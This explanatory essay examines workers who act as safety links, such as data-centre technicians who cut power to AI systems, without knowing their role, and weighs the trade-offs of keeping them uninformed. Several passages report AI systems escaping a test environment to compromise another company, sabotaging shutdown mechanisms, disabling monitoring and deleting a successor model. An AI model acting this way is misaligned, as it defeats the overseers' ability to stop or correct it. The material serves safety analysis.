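# Unwitting human links in AI safety chains and when they fail

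## What is an unwitting human link, and where might AI safety depend on one?

An unwitting human link is a person who helps to stop a hazard without knowing what their action protects against. Such people matter to AI safety because plans for stopping a dangerous AI system tend to rely in the end on something ordinary, such as a power supply or a customer account. The people who look after these things often work far from those who worry about AI. "Unwitting link" is not an established term, unlike "human oversight" and "human in the loop", which describe a person who knowingly supervises an AI system.

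In an invented case, a technician works nights at a data centre. On her 02:00 round she checks a panel with one lamp. If the lamp is amber, she must open a breaker that cuts the power to one row of machines. Nobody lied to her about the lamp, but her instruction sheet gives no reason for the action and the panel hangs next to the chilled-water pumps, so she has always assumed it is a cooling alarm. In fact the row runs an AI system, and the breaker is the manual backup for shutting that system down when the software command fails.

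The safety chain is the sequence of people and devices that must act to stop the hazard. Here it consists of the software that notices a failed shutdown, the wiring to the lamp, the technician and the breaker. A demand is an occasion when someone really needs the safety action, rather than a nightly check or a drill. The technician may read the panel a thousand times before a demand occurs, or one may never occur. Her belief about cooling is a cover story, which is a false or partial reason that a worker receives or infers. A colleague in the same job who knew about the AI system and the danger would be an informed link.

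### Four kinds of ignorance

"Does not know" can mean several things, and they come apart in practice:

- Ignorance of the purpose. The person does not know what the action is for. The technician knows that a breaker cuts power, but not that cutting it is a way to stop an AI system.
- Ignorance of the hazard. The person does not know what harm follows if nobody acts. The technician pictures overheated machines and a repair bill.
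- Ignorance of an AI's involvement. The person may understand that something is wrong without knowing that an AI system is behind it.
- Ignorance of being a safeguard at all. The person takes the action for routine work, like filling in a log.

The technician knows she is a safeguard because she thinks she protects the machines from heat. That gives her some reason to take an amber lamp seriously, though much less than she would have if she knew the truth. A colleague who thought the 02:00 reading was for the electricity accounts would have hardly any reason to take the lamp seriously.

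One real incident comes close to a case in which people lack only the knowledge that an AI is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, escaped a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The defenders knew they were repelling an attack, so they were not unwitting links in the full sense. Still, their success suggests that people can sometimes do their part without knowing about the AI if they can recognize the hazard in another way.

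### Roles that could fit

Data-centre staff are the closest real counterpart to the night technician. Perez lists six sites where someone can halt a running AI agent, from the model itself down to the electricity supply, which a utility or the data centre typically controls. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none in force that covers the power supply. Being able to cut the power is useful partly because a model may resist an instruction to stop. In experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. He adds that the scenarios were stylised and that nobody has real-world base rates.

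Writers on emergency shutdown treat the physical act as the easy part. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down systems that exist only in data centres as "relatively technically straightforward", and much harder once they have spread to personal computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unplugging a data centre from its primary and backup power. Backup power keeps the machines running when the main supply is lost, so a technician who opened one breaker and left the reserve connected might achieve nothing. The same document warns that unplugging a whole site hurts anyone else with important computing there, the sort of harm that would make a person hesitate if they thought they were dealing with a cooling fault.

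In Britain, a 2026 amendment backed by 11 MPs would have required data-centre operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government rejected calls for such a power that September, as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. The exercises would presumably have taught somebody at each company what the equipment was for, though not necessarily the person on the night shift. The documents therefore establish that data-centre staff have a place in the chain, but it is an inference that they would be unaware of it.

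Even a technician who acts perfectly removes only part of the danger. Perez notes that cutting the power doesn't recall messages an agent has already sent or cancel orders it has already placed, and that it may destroy logs investigators would need.

For annotators, who label text or images so that a model can learn from them, the evidence of ignorance about the work's purpose is stronger, and the evidence of a role in safety is weaker. Some of their work is used to build safeguards. According to Time's reporting, as relayed in Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health*, workers at the outsourcing firm Sama read 150 to 250 disturbing passages a day and flagged content to train ChatGPT's filter, for between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Annotators do this work long before anyone makes a request of the model, so a careless label may lead the filter to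 let a harmful request through months later. The claim that the Sama workers did not know the purpose of their work is, again, an inference.

Documented cases of workers not knowing what their work was for come from other kinds of data work. The Intercept (2019) reported that people labelling images through the platform Figure Eight did not know they were working for Google or for the military. A former worker said that contributors usually received some reason for a task but never learned who would benefit, which is a partial cover story. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that the company Appen held $17 million in US military contracts between 2005 and 2020 and did not give its gig workers full details of what their work was for. A man who had transcribed Somali recordings from a refugee camp in Kenya recalled that he and his friends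 used to ask one another what the work was about. A manager who ran Somali teams at his former employer understood the technical aims but did not always know why the client wanted the data. The reporters could not establish whether the man's transcriptions went to the military.

The reason given to a worker can also be true but incomplete. Syrian workers labelled satellite images for a central European firm that, by one account, wanted them for piloting systems in air transport. Global Voices' *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025) found that the firm's website also offers the technology for drones, with surveillance among the uses. Tech Policy Press describes a project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage for an unidentified client. The name suggests the videos were for a detector of faked footage, though this is a guess. If so,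 the people in them were helping to build a safeguard without knowing it.

Annotators often do not know the purpose of their work, and some annotators' work supports safety filters. These two groups plausibly overlap, since both work through the same kinds of platform and contract, but none of these reports shows that they do.

Two further roles are entirely inferred. Firms that make DNA to order or rent out large amounts of computing power may have clerks who check a customer's identity and stated use. An AI system, or a person using one, might have to get past such a clerk to obtain a dangerous DNA sequence or more processors. The clerk probably knows that the check is a security measure but expects fraudsters, and so would not know that an AI was involved or, perhaps, what the hazard was.

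Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, decide which changes enter a piece of shared software. In the July 2026 incident, the escaped agents communicated through a shared repository of software components that they should have been able to read but not modify. Perez found this kind of stopping site in none of the instruments he surveyed. Someone who tightened the repository's permissions just to keep things tidy would have closed the channel without knowing they were a safeguard.

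### The overseer whom the literature describes

Unlike an unwitting link, the person studied in research on human oversight has been given the job deliberately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, attended by researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally", so an organisation must designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. The overseer repeatedly monitors the system, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation,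 and the action must be feasible at that moment.

The night technician meets only part of the Dagstuhl definition of an overseer. She can see the cue and has access to the breaker, but she misreads what the cue means, and the people who wrote her instruction sheet have already assessed the risk and made the decision. She is therefore not an overseer under that definition, so she could easily be absent from an organisation's record of its oversight arrangements and outside any legal duty to train overseers.

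It is unclear whether the technician could still be an effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (adequate knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The technician seems to lack epistemic access. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on these conditions, describes epistemic access as knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. It also links causal power to an overseer's identification with the role, and the technician cannot identify with a role she does not know she has.

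But Sterz and colleagues allow that not every context requires the same level of knowledge. On the nights the designers foresaw, a lamp and a rule are enough for this job, because the designers did the thinking beforehand. If the lamp flickers, though, or a manager rings and asks her to leave the row running until morning, the sheet doesn't cover what to do, and she has to reason from what she believes the lamp is for.

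Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) give a more formal account, closer to her position, in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They model a process that combines person and machine as an oracle machine. In the theory of computation, this is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here, the outside source is the person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and an emergency halt does not count as an output. If a program asks the person questions but none of them is real, the person can only let it run or stop it. The researchers call this trivial monitoring, and they still regard it as a crucial safety role.

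They warn that people doing trivial monitoring may be particularly prone to fatigue, to automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) and to lacking the courage or perceived authority to halt. The technician cannot place too much trust in an AI system she has never heard of, though she can place too much in the panel. Their classification puts insufficient training and other failures of knowledge under the human–machine interface, separately from failures of the human component. On that reading, if she leaves the breaker closed because she thinks the pumps will cope, the fault lies largely with whoever designed the panel and wrote the sheet.

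There is no direct evidence on how unwitting links perform in AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats even checking emergency measures in general against human error, and against exploitation by increasingly capable AI systems, as a significant research challenge. The usable evidence comes from older fields such as nuclear power and medicine, and its relevance to AI safety has to be argued.

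### How a link can fail

In human reliability research, a human error probability is the chance that a person fails at a given step on a given occasion. Specialists also classify failures by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is right but the execution goes wrong, as when the technician means to open breaker 14 and opens 41. In a mistake, she correctly carries out the wrong plan, as when she sees amber, concludes that a pump is underperforming and turns up the chilled water. The third kind is deliberate rule-breaking, usually without any wish to do harm, as when she skips the 02:00 reading and fills in the log at the end of the shift.

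Her ignorance should matter most for mistakes and rule-breaking, because both depend on what she thinks is at stake. Clearer labels on the breakers would prevent some slips regardless of what she believed about the lamp.

Failures can also be divided into omissions and commissions. An omission is a failure to do something necessary, such as leaving the breaker closed on a demand. A commission is a wrong action, such as cutting the power when the lamp is green. An escalator death that Perez describes shows that people can fail to act even when they know about a hazard. In February 2026, a man lay caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. The hazard was in plain view, and nobody needed permission to press the button. This is a single, unusual case, and Perez cites camera research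 in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. It still counts against assuming that an informed person will act.

How much one failure matters depends on how the steps connect. Steps in series must all succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four steps fails once in 100 demands: the lamp turns amber, the technician notices it, she decides to act, and she opens the right breaker. The manual branch then works with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, and fails about four times in 100. With backups in parallel, the failure probabilities are multiplied instead, because the hazard gets through only if every backup fails. If the software shutdown also fails once in 100 demands, both branches fail with probability 0.01 × 0.04, or about once in 2,500 demands.

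That last multiplication is valid only if the branches fail independently. A single fault in the shutdown software could block the command and keep the lamp green, so the technician would walk past it on the night the shutdown was needed.

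## Why would a safety worker be kept uninformed?

Nobody set out to mislead the night technician, but an employer could have reasons to. The work may be secret. The employer may fear that someone will bribe or threaten her, may want to hide the breaker from the AI system, or may think that the truth would bias her judgement. It may also be that no one thought to tell her. Experiments support withholding some information to protect judgement, but that information is the details of a particular case, not the purpose of the job.

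### Secrecy and need-to-know

Under a need-to-know rule, people receive only the information their own work requires, which limits what one careless or disloyal person can give away. AI companies have good reason to want such a rule. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be kept on a few guarded servers, but a new training technique may be simple enough to explain over lunch. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a plan for a US government programme to build AI far beyond human ability, treats a five-minute conversation as enough to leak a secret worth billions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways in which such techniques can get out. Its central principle of defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, staff and systems so that fewer people have complete knowledge.

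The technician needs none of this research to do her job, and she could learn that her breaker stops an AI system without learning how anyone trained it. So a need-to-know rule doesn't obviously require a cover story. Whether she needs to know the breaker's purpose depends on what her work "requires". She can open a breaker on an amber signal without knowing why, but she probably needs to know if her work includes handling situations the instruction sheet doesn't cover. Telling her does reveal that the site runs a system someone might need to stop, and where the equipment for stopping it is, which would both be useful to a saboteur.

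The main reported drawback of compartmentalisation is that it slows work. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* relays Financial Times reporting that, while OpenAI was developing o1 in 2024, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. One source complained, "You either had everything or nothing." The company has since refined the policy. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that it frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe a conflict between security and productivity, which they expect to be acute at their two highest levels of protection.

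Proposals for high-security AI projects also point to ways such projects could weaken safety. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends that decision-makers get alignment researchers' assessments unfiltered by lab executives, and that researchers who contradict those executives have legal protection. It argues that signs of losing control of an AI may be ambiguous and easy to dismiss, and many of the lab insiders interviewed for it doubted that their leaders would act on evidence of deception. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single, heavily guarded international facility but acknowledges that centralising safety research could slow it down. It offers a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, with further trade-offs for security and control.

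Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wants even junior technical staff to be able to halt a training run at once, just as anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. She accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, and would require senior approval for any pause beyond an hour, which she thinks would reduce the risk. Her scheme depends on staff who can recognise a dangerous development. It covers people who work with the models, so it doesn't address what an electrical technician should be told, but someone who thinks amber means a warm pump could not raise this kind of alarm.

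### Bribery and coercion

People cannot reveal what they do not know, so anyone who pays or threatens the technician for details of the AI shutdown will hear only about cooling. Her employer may also be able to skip vetting her, which avoids creating sensitive records that could be stolen. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* points out that the US security-clearance form asks about debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, which is roughly what a blackmailer would want, and that state-backed Chinese hackers stole about 22 million such records.

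Ignorance protects only the information, though. An attacker who already knows about the breaker needs the technician to leave it closed for one night, and her cover story makes her easier to bribe. He can tell her that the pump alarm is faulty and offer her a little money not to trip the row before morning. She would think she was doing someone a favour over a cooling fault. A technician who knew the breaker's real purpose would wonder why anyone would pay for this and would have good reason to report it. Keeping her uninformed therefore helps if the attacker has yet to learn that the breaker exists, but probably hurts if he has the wiring diagram.

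### Hiding the safeguard from the AI system

An AI system that knew about the manual breaker might try to stop anyone from using it. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites tests in which Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, led o1 to believe that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 2% of cases. When it found memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement, it tried to delete its successor in 13% of cases. The tests were staged and used a 2024 model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the tests do show that a model can learn of its developers' plans by reading documents.

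The technician's knowledge is a small part of what a company would have to keep from such a model. The purchase order for the panel, the maintenance tickets and the emergency plan may all describe the breaker, and an AI system that works inside the company may be able to read them. Keeping her uninformed also prevents her from revealing the breaker's purpose in anything she might type or say within the system's reach. Hastings-Woodhouse would prevent this differently. In her plan, someone with a job much like the technician's carries out a pause. This person knows what the pause is for but has no contact with the model while on duty, so that the model cannot manipulate them. The data centre has no outside network connection, so even an order from the US President would have to go through this person.

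Cryptographers have long argued over whether to rely on an opponent's ignorance. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, one of which was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Security should rest entirely on the key, a piece of secret information that the users can easily change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the broader lesson that every secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

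Suppose the AI system in the night-shift example has read everything about the breaker. If the lamp, its wiring and the breaker are out of its reach, it can use that knowledge to keep the power on only by influencing the technician. A safeguard that is secure only while the system doesn't know about her fails Kerckhoffs's test. Her cover story is also a bad secret by his standard because it is hard to replace. A company can change a password in a minute, but once she has learned the truth, it would need a new technician or a new panel. The date of the next drill, or a code word that a manager must give before anyone delays a shutdown, would be a better secret.

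The principle allows secrecy as an extra protection. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes a specialist who had heard that a US government security centre assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Once designers have allowed for that, he sees nothing wrong with also keeping the device secret. British codebreakers lost time on the German Enigma machine because they didn't know how its keyboard connected to its rotors. But keeping the technician ignorant may make her less reliable, while cipher designers lose little by keeping a design secret. The analogy is also loose because a manual shutdown has no key whose secrecy would be enough to protect it.

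A cover story has to last as long as the safeguard does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six technicians share the night shifts and each has a 5% chance per year of finding out what the breaker is for. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that none of them has found out after five years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. But a single leak to the press could inform all six at once, so the story might well last longer than this calculation suggests and then fail within a day. Curiosity like that of the Somali transcriber and his friends also makes a cover story harder to maintain.

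The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a counterexample. According to *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, the US military kept the project's purpose secret from 1942 to 1946 even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, many of them, as at Oak Ridge, without knowing what they were making. But this was in wartime and lasted only four years, and the secrecy failed against the opponent that mattered, the Soviet Union, whose spies were reporting on the bomb from inside the project.

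### Withholding information to improve judgement

The best case for ignorance comes from medicine and forensic science. In a blinded trial, the people who receive, give or assess a treatment do not know which patients are getting it. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of whether this changes the findings. Its most direct comparisons used odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with and without treatment. Across 83 trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessment, the unblinded odds ratio was typically 0.86 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). If blinded assessors found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome to 0.80 times their level without treatment, unblinded assessors would typically put the figure at about 0.69, making the drug look better than it was.

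The reviewers had moderate confidence in that result. For blinding patients and care providers, the ratio was 0.90 and the interval was compatible with no effect, so the evidence is firmer for blinding the people who judge outcomes.

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a test of five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested without notice at some point in the coming year. For each expert, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other examiners, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each expert the old pair, saying it was the one that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The experts had unlimited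 time and were told to ignore the story. Only one called the prints a match again. Three said they definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

With only five people in the sample, four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. No experts re-examined their own old prints without the story, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes. Later work broadly supports the finding. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) reports that context made fingerprint experts more reluctant to declare a match, and that novices were more susceptible than experts. A technician who hears that last month's amber lamp was a false alarm might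 become reluctant in the same way.

Forensic scientists have responded with sequential unmasking, which releases information in stages so that an analyst records each judgement before the next fact can influence it. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed it for DNA evidence in *Sequential Unmasking*. A case manager knows the background and decides what to test. The analyst begins with only the crime-scene sample. She works out which genetic variants it contains, how likely the test is to have missed any, and how many people contributed, then records which variants would include or exclude a person. Next she sees the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be there, such as the victim, and calculates how common the profiles of possible other contributors are in the population. She sees the suspect's profile last.

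In commentaries published with *Sequential Unmasking*, critics replied that the evidence for the problem was thin. Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often such bias affected DNA work, and Brent Ostrum said that several of the supporting studies had tested students. Krane and colleagues agreed that the field needed more research but thought it unwise to assume that DNA analysts were immune.

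In all these examples, the person knows what the task is for. The trial assessor knows she is helping to find out whether a treatment works, and the fingerprint expert knows that an identification could send someone to prison. They lack a detail of the case that would push them towards one answer. Krane and colleagues say they do not want scientists to be blind to information that helps them get reliable results. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, adds that sequential unmasking is more about the order of information than preventing access to it. He would normally let people have relevant information even if it can bias them, except perhaps where it is only slightly relevant and extremely biasing.

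By that standard, an employer could reasonably hide from the technician whether tonight's amber lamp is a drill, or how much money a shutdown would cost, but still tell her that the breaker stops an AI system. A clerk at a DNA firm could likewise check a customer's documents before learning how large the order is, but know that the check exists to keep dangerous sequences from people who might misuse them.

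Knowing the purpose of the job might itself bias a worker. A technician who knew that amber meant a failed AI shutdown might cut the power too readily, or freeze at the thought of what she was doing. But bias needs some ambiguity to have an effect. In earlier experiments with students, Dror and colleagues found that emotional context had little effect when two fingerprints clearly matched or clearly didn't. A lamp that is either green or amber leaves little to interpret, so keeping the technician uninformed would remove little bias. It might help more with an annotator deciding whether a borderline passage is dangerous, though even then, hiding which company's model wrote the passage would usually be enough.

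Purpose and case detail can be hard to separate. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* advises examiners to rely only on information relevant to the task, but Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, found that analysts disagree about which information is relevant. *Decision-making at the crime scene* also says it is unclear how investigators could apply sequential unmasking at a scene.

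### Ignorance that nobody decided on

When a task is outsourced, the reason for it can be lost without anyone intending it. Suppose a safety engineer at the AI company writes a page explaining why one row of machines needs a manual shutdown. The purchasing department reduces the page to a line in a contract with the data centre. A manager there turns that line into a work order, and a subcontractor's supervisor reduces the work order to a sentence on the technician's sheet. Each of them reasonably passes on only what the next person needs in order to act, so the technician never learns the reason for the shutdown.

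In data work, these gaps occur well above the lowest level, as the manager of the Somali transcription teams found. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is neglect, because a client may also want to keep its name or plans quiet. Neglect is probably the most common cause of ignorance in safety work too, but nobody has counted the cases, and this is a guess based on how large organisations tend to run.

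Neglect is also the hardest cause to defend, because it has the drawbacks of secrecy and almost none of the protection. A company that keeps a secret deliberately can list who knows it and periodically review whether to keep it. When a worker is uninformed through neglect, nobody keeps that list or does that review. The contract and the engineer's page stay among the company's ordinary files, where a thief could find them. An AI system with access to those files could learn what the breaker is for while the technician still thinks it is for the pumps.

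## Does knowing the purpose of a task make people more reliable?

If the night technician would do her job equally well without knowing what the breaker is for, keeping her uninformed does no harm, even when it happens through neglect. But knowing might increase her effort, so that she walks to the panel even when she is tired. It might also make her more accurate in reading the lamp and finding the right breaker, or help her notice a problem that isn't on her sheet, such as a lamp that stays green when it should have changed. Most experiments have measured effort or accuracy. The argument that knowing the purpose helps people notice problems relies heavily on a physicist's stories about the Second World War.

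### Uranium at Oak Ridge

In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalls working as a young physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the Manhattan Project's bombs. He says that senior staff at the Oak Ridge plant knew they were separating uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the rest of the uranium, but didn't know how the bomb worked. The workers below them knew even less, and the army wanted to keep it that way. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the plant kept getting the measurement wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why.

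In the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked if they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to. Enough uranium-235 in one place starts a chain reaction, in which particles called neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The army knew roughly how much a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons down, which makes them much better at splitting atoms. Feynman recalled that in water, about a hundredth of the amount could start a reaction that would kill people nearby. Such a reaction killed two workers at Tokaimura, Japan, in 1999.

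Feynman inspected the plant and found it was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the many others just behind the wall. The simple remedies were to put cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the solutions and to keep the boxes apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could be expected "to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works", and that Los Alamos would otherwise not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Once the staff had heard about neutrons, they formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

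Feynman's remark claims more than his story supports. The workers with the container broke no rule, because the people who would have written one didn't know about slow neutrons either. The technician's instructions, by contrast, come from someone who understood the hazard. And because the colonel gave in, nobody found out whether the Oak Ridge staff could have followed the rules without an explanation. The botched measurements are better evidence for Feynman's view, since the staff had instructions for those, but a delicate laboratory procedure is hard to teach from a distance whether or not people know its purpose.

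Staff who understood the hazard still made mistakes. Some months later, two engineers showed Feynman the plans for a new plant, which was supposed to be safe even if any single valve stuck. He couldn't tell whether a symbol on the plans meant a valve or a window, so he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and confirmed that he had accidentally found a flaw.

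### The computing group at Los Alamos

Feynman's other story is about a group that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how a bomb would behave. The army had picked technically gifted young soldiers to run the machines and told them nothing about the numbers they were punching. They completed three problems in nine months. When Feynman took over, he got permission to give them a lecture on what they were doing. They learned, for instance, that higher pressure in the results meant the bomb would release more energy. He remembered a "complete transformation". They worked at night without supervision, invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

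Records confirm much of the increase. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, reports that the group went from less than one problem a month to 12 in the four months from April to July 1945, which matches Feynman's figure of three a month. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the lecture. By Feynman's account, his predecessor, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in experimenting with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone. The group also had better multiplying machines from November 1944. Archer attributes a major part of the speed-up to running up to three problems at once, using a different colour of card for each, so that machines no longer stood idle.

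The timing slightly supports the lecture as the explanation. Feynman replaced Frankel in January 1945, but the group completed nothing in March, and Archer thinks the lecture was probably in April. The operators may also have found ways to use the idle machines because they now cared about the result. But Archer's source for the lecture's effect is a volume of wartime reminiscences, so his account is not independent confirmation. In its own short history, Los Alamos National Laboratory credits Feynman's refinement of the process with cutting a calculation from three months to under three weeks.

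Feynman's telling also leaves out Naomi Livesay and Eleanor Ewing, who, according to Archer, supervised the operators. Such omissions are common in the early histories. Lewis (2021) points out in *Trinity by the Numbers* that the most-cited accounts of the laboratory's computing came from people interested mainly in machines, who neglected the group, mostly women at first, that calculated by hand.

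The operators were also unusual workers. Their detachment had the highest average score of any unit on the army's classification test, and one of them, John Kemeny, later co-invented the programming language BASIC. People like that could use a lecture on bomb physics to improve their methods a great deal. A technician whose job involves one lamp and one breaker has much less room to invent a better method.

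### Effort

Experimenters can randomly choose who is told a task's purpose, which avoids most of the difficulties with Feynman's stories. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Their job was to click on the exact centre of each of 90 cells in a medical image, which took about five minutes.

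Everyone first watched a training video. One group heard that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers who had more images than they could label, and the video thanked them. A second group got the same practical instructions but no reason for the work, and their video called the cells "objects of interest". The third group also got no reason and was warned that nobody would record their labels.

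Among those who knew the purpose, 80.6% labelled at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those who got no reason and 72.3% of those who knew that their work would be discarded. Pay fell from ten cents for the first image to two cents for later ones. Among those who knew the purpose, 45.6% labelled five or more images, compared with 37.1% of those who got no reason.

The true effect of knowing the purpose may be larger, because some of the uninformed workers guessed at one. One correctly assumed that the "objects" were cells and found this fairly interesting. The technician also guessed, wrongly, that the lamp was a cooling alarm.

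Some of the gain may also have come from the thanks. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec paid 104 MIT students to find pairs of the letter "s" on sheets of jumbled letters, with the pay falling for each new sheet. They gave none of the students a reason for the task. Students completed an average of 9.0 sheets when the experimenter looked over each one and filed it, 6.8 when the experimenter put it on a pile unread, and 6.3 when the experimenter shredded it immediately. A supervisor might therefore keep up the technician's effort by visibly reading her log, without telling her anything about the AI system.

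Knowing the purpose of a task can raise effort in ordinary jobs as well. *The significance of task significance* (2008) reports that fundraising callers performed better after an intervention designed to show them that their work mattered, compared with both their own earlier results and two other groups of callers.

But the technician has only one panel to read, so her employer needs her not to skip it and has no use for extra output. The closest experiments to this are on hand-washing in a US hospital. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, put signs above 66 soap and gel dispensers and weighed the contents to see how much the staff used in two weeks. Where the sign read "Hand hygiene prevents patients from catching diseases", use rose from 37% of the contents to 54%. Neither a sign that replaced "patients" with "you" nor one with the slogan "Gel in, wash out" made a significant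 difference.

In a second experiment, trained observers secretly watched staff in eight hospital units. In the four units with the sign about patients, staff cleaned their hands on 81% of required occasions before the signs went up and 89% afterwards, so the share they missed fell by more than two-fifths. In the four units with the sign about personal risk, the figure stayed at 80%. The difference between the two groups after the signs went up was only just statistically significant. The observers must also often have counted the same person several times, so the evidence is weaker than 567 observations might suggest.

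Everyone in the hospital already knew why they should wash their hands, so Grant and Hofmann tested a reminder of the purpose rather than comparing informed people with uninformed ones. If even doctors and nurses need reminding, telling the technician once on her first day may not do much. The signs had no visible effect on support staff such as technicians and porters, whose jobs are the most like hers. But these staff already complied 89% of the time, and the observers recorded only 82 occasions for them in the units with the patient sign, so the lack of effect could easily be chance.

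### Accuracy

People who try harder do not necessarily make fewer mistakes. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* measured accuracy as the share of cells for which a worker clicked within two pixels of the true centre. Knowing the purpose raised this share by only 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 4. American workers may have improved slightly, but Indian workers did not.

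Workers who knew that nobody would keep their labels did clearly worse, by 7.2 points, but they later rated the task as no less meaningful than workers who were given no reason for it. They were probably careless because they knew nobody would check, not because the work felt pointless. This matters for the numerical penalty that some human reliability methods apply to meaningless work, since a worker who isn't told the purpose may still believe that somebody needs the result. The technician thinks she is protecting the machines, so she is more like the workers who were given no reason. Her colleague who thinks the reading goes into an accounts file that nobody opens is more like the workers who knew their labels would be thrown away.

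Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, found a different result among volunteers. They emailed 3,300 randomly chosen members of Zooniverse, a website where the public helps with research. The volunteers looked at photographs of grazing land in Kenya and answered six questions about each, such as whether it contained trees or animals. A third of the invitations included an extra sentence saying that the work would advance crowd science and machine learning, and the project page repeated the point. This group answered all six questions correctly in 49% of its classifications, compared with 35% for the group without the sentence. But the informed group classified fewer photographs, so the two groups produced about the same amount of good work.

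The sentence may have raised scores by 14 points because it made people more careful, or because it attracted different volunteers. Lyons and Zhang could not separate the two explanations, though their survey of the volunteers suggests that the mix of people did change. The study was also small, with only 197 participants. A third group read instead that their labour would save the researchers time and the cost of hiring students. They got 45% right, which was not significantly different from the 35%, but was also close to the informed group's score, so it is unclear whether knowing the purpose was what mattered. All the participants knew they were helping scientists to classify vegetation, so none were as uninformed as the technician.

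When recruiting, it may not matter much to an employer whether stating the purpose of a task attracts careful people or motivates the people hired to take more care, since both produce careful workers. The difference matters much more for someone already on the night shift, because telling her the purpose can't affect who was hired.

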